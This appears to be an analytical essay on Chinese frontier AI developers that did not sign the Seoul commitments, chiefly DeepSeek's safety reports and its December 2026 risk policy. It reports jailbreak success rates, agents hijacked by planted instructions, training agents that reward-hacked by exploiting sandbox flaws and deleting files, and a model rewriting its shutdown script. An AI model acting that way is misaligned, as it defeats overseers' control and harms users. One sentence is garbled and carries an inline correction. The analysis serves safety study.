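# Frontier AI developers outside the Seoul safety commitments and what they have published on safety

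## The Seoul commitments and the developers that did not sign them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge that sixteen AI companies made to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised to publish a policy explaining how it would measure severe risks from its most advanced models and when it would hold a model back. Four more companies joined in February 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, four Chinese developers with some of the strongest models outside the United States, are among the developers that never joined. Their record on safety helps show how such policies spread. If companies write them because their competitors have them, firms that made no commitment should eventually publish them too. Otherwise, someone probably has to secure a policy from each company individually.

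### What the signatories promised

The Seoul commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, gives them in full. The first four contain the main commitments. The companies agree to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds, which are levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. They must explain how they will keep risks below those levels, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by guarding its unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They must also set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme case means not developing or deploying it at all.

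In the other four paragraphs, companies agree to keep improving these methods, assign responsibility and resources for them, report publicly on how they are carrying out the pledge, and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking the results. The companies were to publish all of this in a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025.

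The commitments leave a great deal to each company. They don't list severe risks or give any numbers. A company can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or where it is used, as long as it is possible to tell when the model has crossed the threshold. The company may change its approach later if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. Nobody enforces the commitments. Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a company published the document, which is also the easiest thing to look for at companies that never signed.

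### The twenty names

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai (now also called Z.ai) from China.

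The UK government's page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an update dated 7 February 2025 that records additional organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them the same day: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The Paris summit, where the frameworks were due, opened three days later. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers there dwelt more on the benefits of AI than on its risks. That emphasis is unlikely to have helped recruit companies beyond the twenty that had signed.

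In May 2024 the British press release described the sixteen signatories as representing the most significant AI companies in the world. Only one of them was Chinese. The release lists the companies that agreed, not those the two governments invited, so "non-signatory" is a neutral term for a developer that may have refused or may never have been asked.

### Frontier-capable developers outside the list

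Many AI companies have not signed the Seoul commitments, but most of them have models far too weak to pose the risks the commitments address. The relevant non-signatories are frontier developers, whose best model is level with the strongest available or some months behind. Deciding which developers qualify is not straightforward.

Among the developers that did not sign, Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, has the best claim to be at the frontier. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it put the weights online in early November. Anyone can download, run and alter open weights, and the developer can't recall them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the version then in use. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*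 (2026) noted that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

Four days after the launch, the firm replaced the index. In the new version, 60% of the score comes from tests whose questions or answers are private (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi scored 46 on the new index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, although the models had not changed. One plausible reason is that public test questions leak into training data and raise some models' scores more than others', though the new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi took 93 days to reach a level previously associated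 with a closed American model, which is consistent with "some months behind".

DeepSeek was far from the frontier on the new index as a whole but did better on one component. Its V4.1 Flash scored 32 overall, 26 points below the leader and below even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model that scored 36. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) also gives results for the component, a coding test of 132 tasks from real open-source projects, where a solution counts only if it meets the standard for merging into the project. DeepSeek's model passed 28% of the tasks, more than Kimi (25.5%) or Gemini 4 Argon, a leading Google model (25.7%).

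The evidence is thinner for the other developers. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), though size alone doesn't establish capability. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that Alibaba kept the model's weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Xiaomi, better known for phones, had one of the top open-weight models until Kimi overtook it. *Red Lines* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on national security, counts seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Of these, only MiniMax and Zhipu signed the commitments, in Seoul or soon after. ByteDance isn't among the seven, although the same report mentions its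 Doubao 2.0 model as part of the wave of Chinese releases in February 2026. StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, is also missing from the British list.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card that the American non-profit publishes about twice a year, provides a ready-made rule for sorting these companies. It covers companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that did so earlier and are still investing in new frontier systems. For the July 2026 edition, the institute used the 11 April standings from Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, considered each company's continued investment, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Of the nine companies selected, seven are Seoul signatories, and the other two are Alibaba's cloud division and DeepSeek.

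DeepSeek had no model in the top ten in April, but the institute made an exception and kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research aimed at superintelligence. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cut-off. The exception seems sensible to me because the main weakness of rankings is that they change faster than companies do.

[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The exception is sensible, because rankings move faster than companies do."]

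Moonshot was not among the nine in July, but by October it had the top-scoring open-weight model in the world.

CNAS objects to any test that judges a model by comparing it with others. It argues that a model able to run a cyberattack on its own is dangerous whether or not a better American model exists. CNAS is making a case for treating Chinese AI as a security threat, but the argument applies to models from any country. It also reveals a problem with the Seoul definition of frontier AI, which covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under a strict reading, a developer three months behind has no frontier model, and signing would oblige it to do very little. Leaderboard position plus continued investment is a more useful test. Moonshot passes on position, DeepSeek and Alibaba pass at least on investment, and ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu probably pass too.

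### Four kinds of document

Companies publish many documents about safety, and it is easy to credit a company with one kind when it has published another.

A safety framework is a company's policy for its AI models, including ones that may not exist yet. It states which severe risks the company tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and when the company would withhold a model. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Having a framework is not much of an achievement in itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would still score only 54%, three times the median.

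When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, it described how it had measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called that account unusually frank and noted that it appeared in a launch post rather than a technical report. A safety result like this can be more informative than a vague policy, but it concerns one named model and doesn't commit Moonshot to anything for the next one.

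A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits, test results and safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card of March 2023 is an early example. A card may report that a model stayed below a threshold, but a framework has to define that threshold.

Signed pledges, such as the Seoul commitments, are promises to do something, often to write another safety document, and developers may not keep them. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from the company.

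Some documents fall between these kinds. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of a "systemic risk management policy". According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the policy sorts unreleased models into three tiers and requires approval from an internal ethics committee to release open weights for the upper two. The policy does much of what a framework does under another name, so the July index's entry that DeepSeek has no framework is out of date.

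### Three routes to a safety policy

A company might adopt such a policy because its competitors have one. Governments might also convene companies and obtain a shared promise from them, as Britain and South Korea did in Seoul. Or a body outside government might help by supplying templates, advice or a model text. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, does this through *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which indexes the published frameworks, links to example drafts and offers help to developers who want to write their own. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and DeepSeek's policy refers to that framework's red-line categories, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

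These routes correspond roughly to an older distinction from sociology. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, above all the state. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy others that look successful or legitimate. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share training and networks and carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

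Companies copying their peers is mimetic pressure, and conditions seem to favor it because nobody really knows what an adequate AI safety framework contains. Intermediaries work mostly through normative pressure. DiMaggio and Powell included persuasion and invitations in coercive pressure, as well as force, so the term can cover a voluntary pledge even though it seems harsh. A company that needs a government's goodwill has reasons to accept its invitation.

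They also warned that the three are hard to separate in practice, and the early history of safety frameworks supports this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says companies began publishing them in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. OpenAI adopted its own the same year. It may have been following a competitor, but the British government had also encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that November, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The heads of two intermediaries, METR and Concordia AI, later welcomed the Seoul commitments in the British press release.

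It is nearly impossible to isolate the effect of imitation among signatories. A company that published a framework in early 2025 may have been copying Anthropic, but it had also promised two governments that it would publish one. Non-signatories had made no such promise and faced no Seoul deadline, but they could read every framework their rivals published, and they compete for many of the same users. If mimetic pressure is strong enough to work without a government commitment, its effect should be visible among these companies.

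The companies that did not sign are an imperfect control group. They may have been the least interested in safety policies already, in which case their lack of published policies is weak evidence about how imitation works elsewhere. Chinese developers also answer to Chinese regulators, and China's state-linked AI Industry Alliance organised its own safety pledge in December 2024. A non-signatory's policy therefore needs closer examination before it counts as imitation. Thresholds or procedures that match a rival's framework would suggest copying, particularly if the policy appeared soon after the rival's. Categories taken from a Concordia AI document would suggest an intermediary's influence, and a text that follows the headings of a regulation would suggest the state's.

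## What DeepSeek disclosed about safety before December 2026

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, the reasoning model that made it famous outside China, in January 2025. R1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes a last stage of training in which DeepSeek rewarded the model for helpful and safe answers as well as for correct reasoning.

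Outside researchers soon found that this gave little protection. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an academic study from April 2025, reported that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. The study also used R1 to write jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), which worked on R1 itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta. There was also some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3, a DeepSeek model from December 2024 built on the same base.

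### The safety report in Nature

DeepSeek published its own safety test results in September 2025, in a long safety report in the supplementary material to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper in *Nature*. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its models' safety risks. By then R1's weights had been public for eight months. DeepSeek must have done some of the testing after the release, because it collected several of the scores in April 2025 and compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched that February.

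The report gives separate results for R1 alone and for R1 behind the external filter in DeepSeek's own service. Anyone who downloads the weights gets R1 without this filter. The filter first checks each user's query against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to V3 with eleven written safety standards, and V3 judges whether the service should withdraw the answer. The standards cover advice on weapons and hacking, as well as profanity, unverified investment tips and ways around network restrictions.

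DeepSeek ran three main sets of tests. The first used six public benchmarks: Simple Safety Tests, BBQ, Anthropic Red Team, XSTest, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench. Together they cover areas such as self-harm, social bias, violent or illegal requests, and needless refusals. For the second, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in each of 28 categories, in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. The third combined those questions with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. In the second and third sets, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or a refusal.

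| Model | Average safety score on six public benchmarks | Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6% | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 93.6% | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 92.2% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 95.3% | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.3% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 91.5% | 17.6% | 36.4% |
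| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 95.0% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 85.9% | 25.2% | 85.9% |

The difference between R1's average scores on the public benchmarks with and without the filter comes entirely from HarmBench, the only benchmark for which DeepSeek gave both figures. R1 scored 89.3% on HarmBench with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributed the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which are a fairly minor worry.

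Without the filter, jailbreak prompts raised R1's rate of unsafe answers from about a quarter to 85.9%. With the filter, the rate was only 4.3%, because the service refused 87.3% of the questions. Jailbreak prompts presumably contain more of the listed keywords, so the filter catches more of them.

DeepSeek concluded that R1's own safety was "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. The comparison is about right for plain questions and for a further test in 50 languages, where R1 alone scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%. It is clearly wrong for jailbreaks, which produced unsafe answers from R1 almost three times as often as from GPT-4o.

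DeepSeek acknowledged that open-weight models run locally have worse jailbreak problems because they have no filter, and it advised developers to add one. It also warned that further training can damage a public model's built-in protections. The missing filter can't explain all of R1's weakness, because V3 also had no filter in the comparable test and gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time. The two models share a base, so the difference between them probably comes from what DeepSeek did to R1 afterwards, as the evidence in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* had suggested.

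The US government reached a similar result on jailbreaks the same month. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a common jailbreaking technique got R1-0528, a later version of R1 and the most secure of the three, to respond to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, would follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to do so as those built on leading American models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

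The announcement is openly political and includes a statement from the US commerce secretary that American AI "dominates". But the jailbreak finding doesn't depend on trusting CAISI, because DeepSeek had published an almost equally bad figure for an earlier version of its model, using different prompts.

### A safety result without a policy

DeepSeek was candid in publishing a table in which its best-known model did worst. But the *Nature* paper presents safety results, not a safety framework. It covers two models that DeepSeek had already released and sets no score at which the company would hold a model back.

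The tests also mostly check whether a model answers questions it should refuse, while frameworks are mainly about severe risks. Testing for those risks means measuring how much the model could really help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, or whether it could escape human control. A very capable model may be dangerous even if it refuses most requests, though poor refusals may do little damage if the model knows little. DeepSeek recognised part of this problem in its ethics statement, which says that better reasoning could make dangerous plans, such as instructions for explosives, more workable. The safety report includes no measurement of this effect.

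### Hacking scores in the V4 and V4.1 reports

DeepSeek released a preview of its next flagship, V4, in April 2026. No heading in the contents list of the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), concerns safety. The headings cover the model's architecture, computing infrastructure, training and benchmark results, then Chinese writing, search, office work and coding. DeepSeek had built its 1,120 questions to monitor the safety of its models, and it could have run them on V4 with fairly few resources.

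The same month, CAISI tested V4 Pro, the larger version, on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek had estimated three to six months from its own reasoning tests. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The results cover capability and cost, but not jailbreaks or agent hijacking. Neither document therefore shows whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses that both it and CAISI had found in R1.

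In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade in its AI Safety Index. DeepSeek hadn't answered the institute's survey, so the graders had to rely on public material. The grade is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek's disclosure was poor, but weaker evidence that its safety practices were poor.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on the model DeepSeek released in September 2026, gives scores on three cyber security benchmarks, which bear on a severe risk. V4.1-Flash scored 62.8% on SEC-Bench Pro, up from 30.9% for its predecessor, V4-Flash. On ExploitGym the score rose from 1.8% to 15.3%, still below the 33.7% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

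DeepSeek listed these scores alongside those for coding and office tasks, and called the model the new leader in cyber security among open-source models. It added one sentence saying that such abilities can be used for good or harm and encouraging people to use them responsibly, for instance in defence. A developer with a safety framework would have had to compare an eightfold rise on a hacking test with a threshold, and decide whether the weights needed more protection before release. The report's evaluation has no safety category and mentions no such threshold.

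### Agents that attacked their training environment

DeepSeek disclosed more about how its models behaved during training. V4.1-Flash learned partly by working as an agent in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from other systems, and DeepSeek ran millions of them at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents frequently attempted reward hacking, meaning they tried to collect the reward for a task without doing the task as intended.

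Some agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws, including one in AppArmor, a part of Linux that restricts what programs can do. Others got answers through services that store copies of software packages. Agents also deleted essential system files, and sometimes the entire file system. DeepSeek responded by giving each sandbox its own AppArmor restrictions and tighter network rules. It also treated any crash an agent caused as a failed attempt and reported it to the training system.

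These measures didn't end the problem. When DeepSeek tested the finished model on coding tasks, it restricted internet access and cleared stored files that might reveal answers. During one cybersecurity benchmark, agents still took apart core packages of the Ubuntu operating system to look for flaws. DeepSeek warned that standard testing set-ups are becoming easier for models to game, and urged other researchers to make detecting this a priority.

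DeepSeek describes the sandbox platform in a separate paper, Yan, Luo and colleagues' *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026). The trade publication DIGITIMES also covered the behaviour in *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026), presenting it as a finding from the latest paper by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

DeepSeek's account of these training incidents is probably the most useful thing it published about severe risk in the period. An agent that attacks its own sandbox to earn a reward is a small, contained example of a developer losing control of a system. Yet DeepSeek discussed the incidents in a section on computing infrastructure, between sandbox scheduling and reasoning effort control. It did not report how often they occurred, so nobody can compare the next model with this one on this behaviour. It also did not say what behaviour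 would lead it to halt training.

Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, had found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, though gaps remained. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which was published on 26 November. It found that an updated V4 Pro had weaker dangerous capabilities than the leading models, but that determined attackers could often get past its safeguards.

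### Missing work or unpublished work

DeepSeek's silence on severe risks could mean that it was doing nothing about them or that it chose not to publish its work. The answer seems to be different for ordinary harmful content.

To limit harmful content, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for safe answers, ran a filter on its own service and built a large set of test questions. With all that in place in 2025, the company is unlikely to have released V4 without checking its answers at all. The V4 report's lack of a safety section looks more like a decision about what to publish, perhaps because its readers wanted to know about efficiency and benchmark scores. *Nature*'s reviewers may have expected a discussion of risks that nobody required in a company's own technical report.

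There is much less evidence of DeepSeek's work on severe risks. Its hacking scores show that it measured one dangerous capability, but it measured coding ability in the same way and apparently for the same reason. DeepSeek had signed the AIIA commitments, the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024, but a signature doesn't show that it did any testing. The strongest evidence is its contract with Concordia AI, which shows that DeepSeek was paying for tests of severe risks before it published its risk management policy in December 2026, so at least some work supported the policy. The contract doesn't show whether DeepSeek also ran its own tests, since a company might hire an outside group to check its own results or because it has none.

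By the time the commissioned assessment was published in November, DeepSeek's own service may also have already replaced the model it covered, V4 Pro. According to a September 2026 post on PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, DeepSeek planned to redirect all V4 Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September. V4.1-Flash scored 15.3% on ExploitGym, against 5.4% for V4 Pro.

On either reading, there is little evidence that rivals' frameworks shaped DeepSeek's disclosures in these 22 months. DeepSeek did follow its competitors in how it tested R1. It used hostile prompts that Anthropic had collected, had an OpenAI model judge the answers, and ranked itself against both companies. Their frameworks were just as easy to find, but the safety report on R1 has no thresholds like theirs. If DeepSeek was doing severe-risk work in private, its competitors' example was not enough reason for it to publish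 that work.

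## DeepSeek's risk management policy of December 2026

DeepSeek had no public policy on severe risks until 3 December 2026, when it posted the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* in its website's Transparency Center. The document summarises an internal policy that DeepSeek has not published in full. The policy covers both ways DeepSeek distributes its models, as a hosted service through its website and API (the interface that lets other software call a model) and as open weights. The most detailed press account is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, written for the Chinese technology site Zhidx.

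According to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, DeepSeek cites rapid growth in what models can do as a reason for the policy. It adds that more and more research suggests the most advanced models may already be capable of "systemic" harm, roughly harm on the scale of a whole society.

DeepSeek says it is not retreating from open weights. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that the policy's stated purpose is to manage the risks of open release while keeping its benefits. DeepSeek lists benefits including faster research, outside inspection of how models behave, and data that stays on users' own machines. It also argues that defenders can adapt open models to their needs, which leaves everyone less dependent on a few closed systems.

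### The four risk areas

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In the first two areas, 刘 reports, DeepSeek is concerned that AI makes attacks easier for people who want to do harm, for example by helping them design a weapon. Harmful manipulation means changing what people believe or do on a large scale, through persuasion or deception. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. According to 赵, DeepSeek includes here behaviours such as a model copying or improving itself, resisting changes to its goals, and seeking power.

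Before a release, DeepSeek tests the model in each area and asks, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek includes the second question because it distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to.

DeepSeek's 2025 safety report on R1 had dealt mainly with the third question.

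DeepSeek then combines the test results with a risk model, an account of how an ability could lead to harm. 程 reports that for each kind of harm, DeepSeek records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The marginal contribution is presumably what the model adds to what people can already get, and the cumulative contribution is presumably the combined effect of this and earlier releases.

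### How the tiers work

DeepSeek compares each candidate model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. Based on this comparison, it places the candidate in one of three tiers for each risk area.

| Tier | The candidate's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
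|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

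At every tier, DeepSeek also tests a model that it plans to release openly without the filters that surround its own service.

A red line is a level of risk that a model must not reach. It appears to be the only limit in the policy that does not depend on what other models can do. For L3, the analysis has to show that the model is below the line by a margin, which DeepSeek has to record internally.

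DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area, regardless of a model's overall ranking. V4.1-Flash shows why this is sensible. Despite its modest general ranking, it led open-source models in cyber security by DeepSeek's account, though it was well behind the best closed ones. Under the new rules, it would therefore have been L2 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval before publishing it.

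DeepSeek uses three layers of safeguards. First, it filters dangerous material out of the training data and trains the model to behave safely. Second, it puts external filters around its own service. Third, for open weights, it publishes a model card (a short system card) and relies on licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises measures that still work after release. This favours the first layer, since the external filters run only on DeepSeek's servers.

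The licence terms look like a weak safeguard. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use them for any purpose. Banning cyberattacks would require a different licence or an extra document, and neither would do much to stop an attacker who already has the weights.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model. Phoenix Technology, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that DeepSeek can then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

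### Who approves a release

DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee, which the company had not previously disclosed, approves L2 and L3 weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts.

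DeepSeek also keeps the teams that run safety evaluations separate from those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. This should protect the evaluators from pressure to meet a launch date. The committee that weighs their evidence has less protection because it includes staff from the teams that build the models and turn them into products. Press accounts don't cover how the committee votes or whether its safety members can block a release on their own.

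### Why open weights need a separate approval

A model that DeepSeek has cleared for its hosted service does not automatically qualify for open release. DeepSeek can filter requests, suspend accounts and withdraw a model on its own service, but not once the weights are public.

Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro, published a week before the policy, show that the filters can make a large difference. In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews. The filter had made an even larger difference to how R1 responded to jailbreaks.

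A model could pass for the service but fail for open release. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new DeepSeek model solves 72 of 100 hacking challenges, while the best downloadable model solves 45 and the best closed one solves 70. In the other three risk areas, the new model is weaker than existing open models, so it is rated L1. It is rated L3 for cyberattacks, and that rating alone determines how DeepSeek must treat the weights.

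For the hosted service, the evaluators test the model with the filters on. The filters stop nearly all attempts to attack real systems, and DeepSeek can watch for the rest. The evaluators judge the remaining risk acceptable, and the model goes online.

To decide whether to release the weights, the evaluators repeat the tests with the filters off, and the model now attempts most of the attacks. Suppose the red line is the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help, and the model does this in one trial out of twenty. DeepSeek might argue that the ability is too unreliable to cross the line, but it could hardly document that the model is comfortably below it. The weights stay private at least until DeepSeek has removed some of the model's hacking ability and tested it again.

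### Whether the standard loosens as rivals release more

In this example, DeepSeek could also wait. If a closed rival reached 85 the following spring, DeepSeek's model would drop from L3 to L2. If another developer then published weights that scored 75, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1. DeepSeek could then publish the unchanged model after an ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis or a committee vote.

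The rule can be put in symbols. Let *c* be the candidate's ability in one risk area, *o* that of the best downloadable model and *f* that of the best closed model. Assuming *o* is below *f*:

- L1 means *c* < *o*.
- L2 means *o* ≤ *c* < *f*.
- L3 means *c* ≥ *f*.

Nobody can recall published weights, so in practice *o* can rise but not fall, and the upper limit of L1 rises with it. A relative standard therefore lets the permitted level of danger increase over time. If one developer carelessly publishes a dangerous model, that model becomes the reference point, and press accounts of the policy mention no requirement that anyone find it safe first.

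The argument for such a rule is that an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one, so withholding the weaker model would hinder researchers and defenders while protecting almost nobody. This is reasonable for a single release, but less convincing when the weaker model is cheaper to run or easier to retrain, because it may then reach people who could not have used the stronger one. A long series of releases can also greatly increase risk, even if each adds only a little to the last.

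DeepSeek seems to have anticipated this problem, since it records both the marginal and cumulative contribution of each release. It also promises to stop any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable, apparently including L1 models. These provisions could keep the standard from drifting, but they depend on judgments that DeepSeek makes in private. An automatic rule would be firmer, such as requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of hacking ability, regardless of what other models are available to download.

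The standard can also become stricter. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If the leading closed models don't improve while DeepSeek's do, DeepSeek will reach L3 sooner. Testing closed models through an API may have a similar effect. These models often refuse hacking tasks, so they may score below their real ability. That would set the L3 boundary too low and make DeepSeek more cautious than it intended.

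For now, L2 probably matters more than L3. CAISI judged in April that DeepSeek was some months behind the frontier, and a company in that position will often match the best open model in some risk area but seldom the best closed one.

### The Seoul commitments, item by item

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found strong similarities between the Seoul commitments and the AIIA commitments, which DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had already signed. Both include promises to look for severe threats through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model. DeepSeek's new policy goes further than a promise to test and covers much of what the Seoul signatories agreed to publish.

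| Seoul commitment | DeepSeek's policy | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training | Tests in four areas before release, within a policy meant to cover the model's whole life | Good |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Tiers relative to other models, plus red lines without fixed numbers | Partial |
| Explain how safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds | Three layers of safeguards | Good |
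| Decide in advance when to withhold a model | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and an extra condition for L3 weights | Good for release, unclear for development |
| Keep improving the methods | A stated intention to let the policy evolve | General |
| Assign responsibility and resources | An ethics committee and separate evaluation teams | Good on responsibility |
| Report publicly on progress | A model card with every general-purpose model | Good, with gaps at L3 |
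| Explain what part outsiders play | Outside results in model cards, and outside experts by invitation | Partial |

The policy matches the Seoul commitments least closely on thresholds. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment, so an outsider cannot tell when a model has crossed a red line or how much room counts as a safety margin. The tiers are easier to check because anyone can run the same hacking test on DeepSeek's published model and a rival's, though people could disagree about which tests and rival models to use.

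DeepSeek is fairly specific about when it will withhold model weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the L3 rule bars publication unless DeepSeek has documented a sufficient margin. The Seoul signatories also agreed not to develop a model at all in the extreme case. The measures in press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mostly concern release, and none is a rule for halting training. DeepSeek has practical reasons to want such a rule, because V4.1-Flash's agents attacked their own sandboxes during training.

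Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro is one good example of outside review at DeepSeek. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, which were not flattering, and the two had agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the results. But DeepSeek chose the evaluator, and Concordia AI had helped to write the framework from which DeepSeek took its red-line categories. The policy requires model cards to summarise any outside evaluation, which is a weaker promise than commissioning one for every major model.

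Reporting is the most useful part of the policy for outsiders. 程 lists what a model card must contain:

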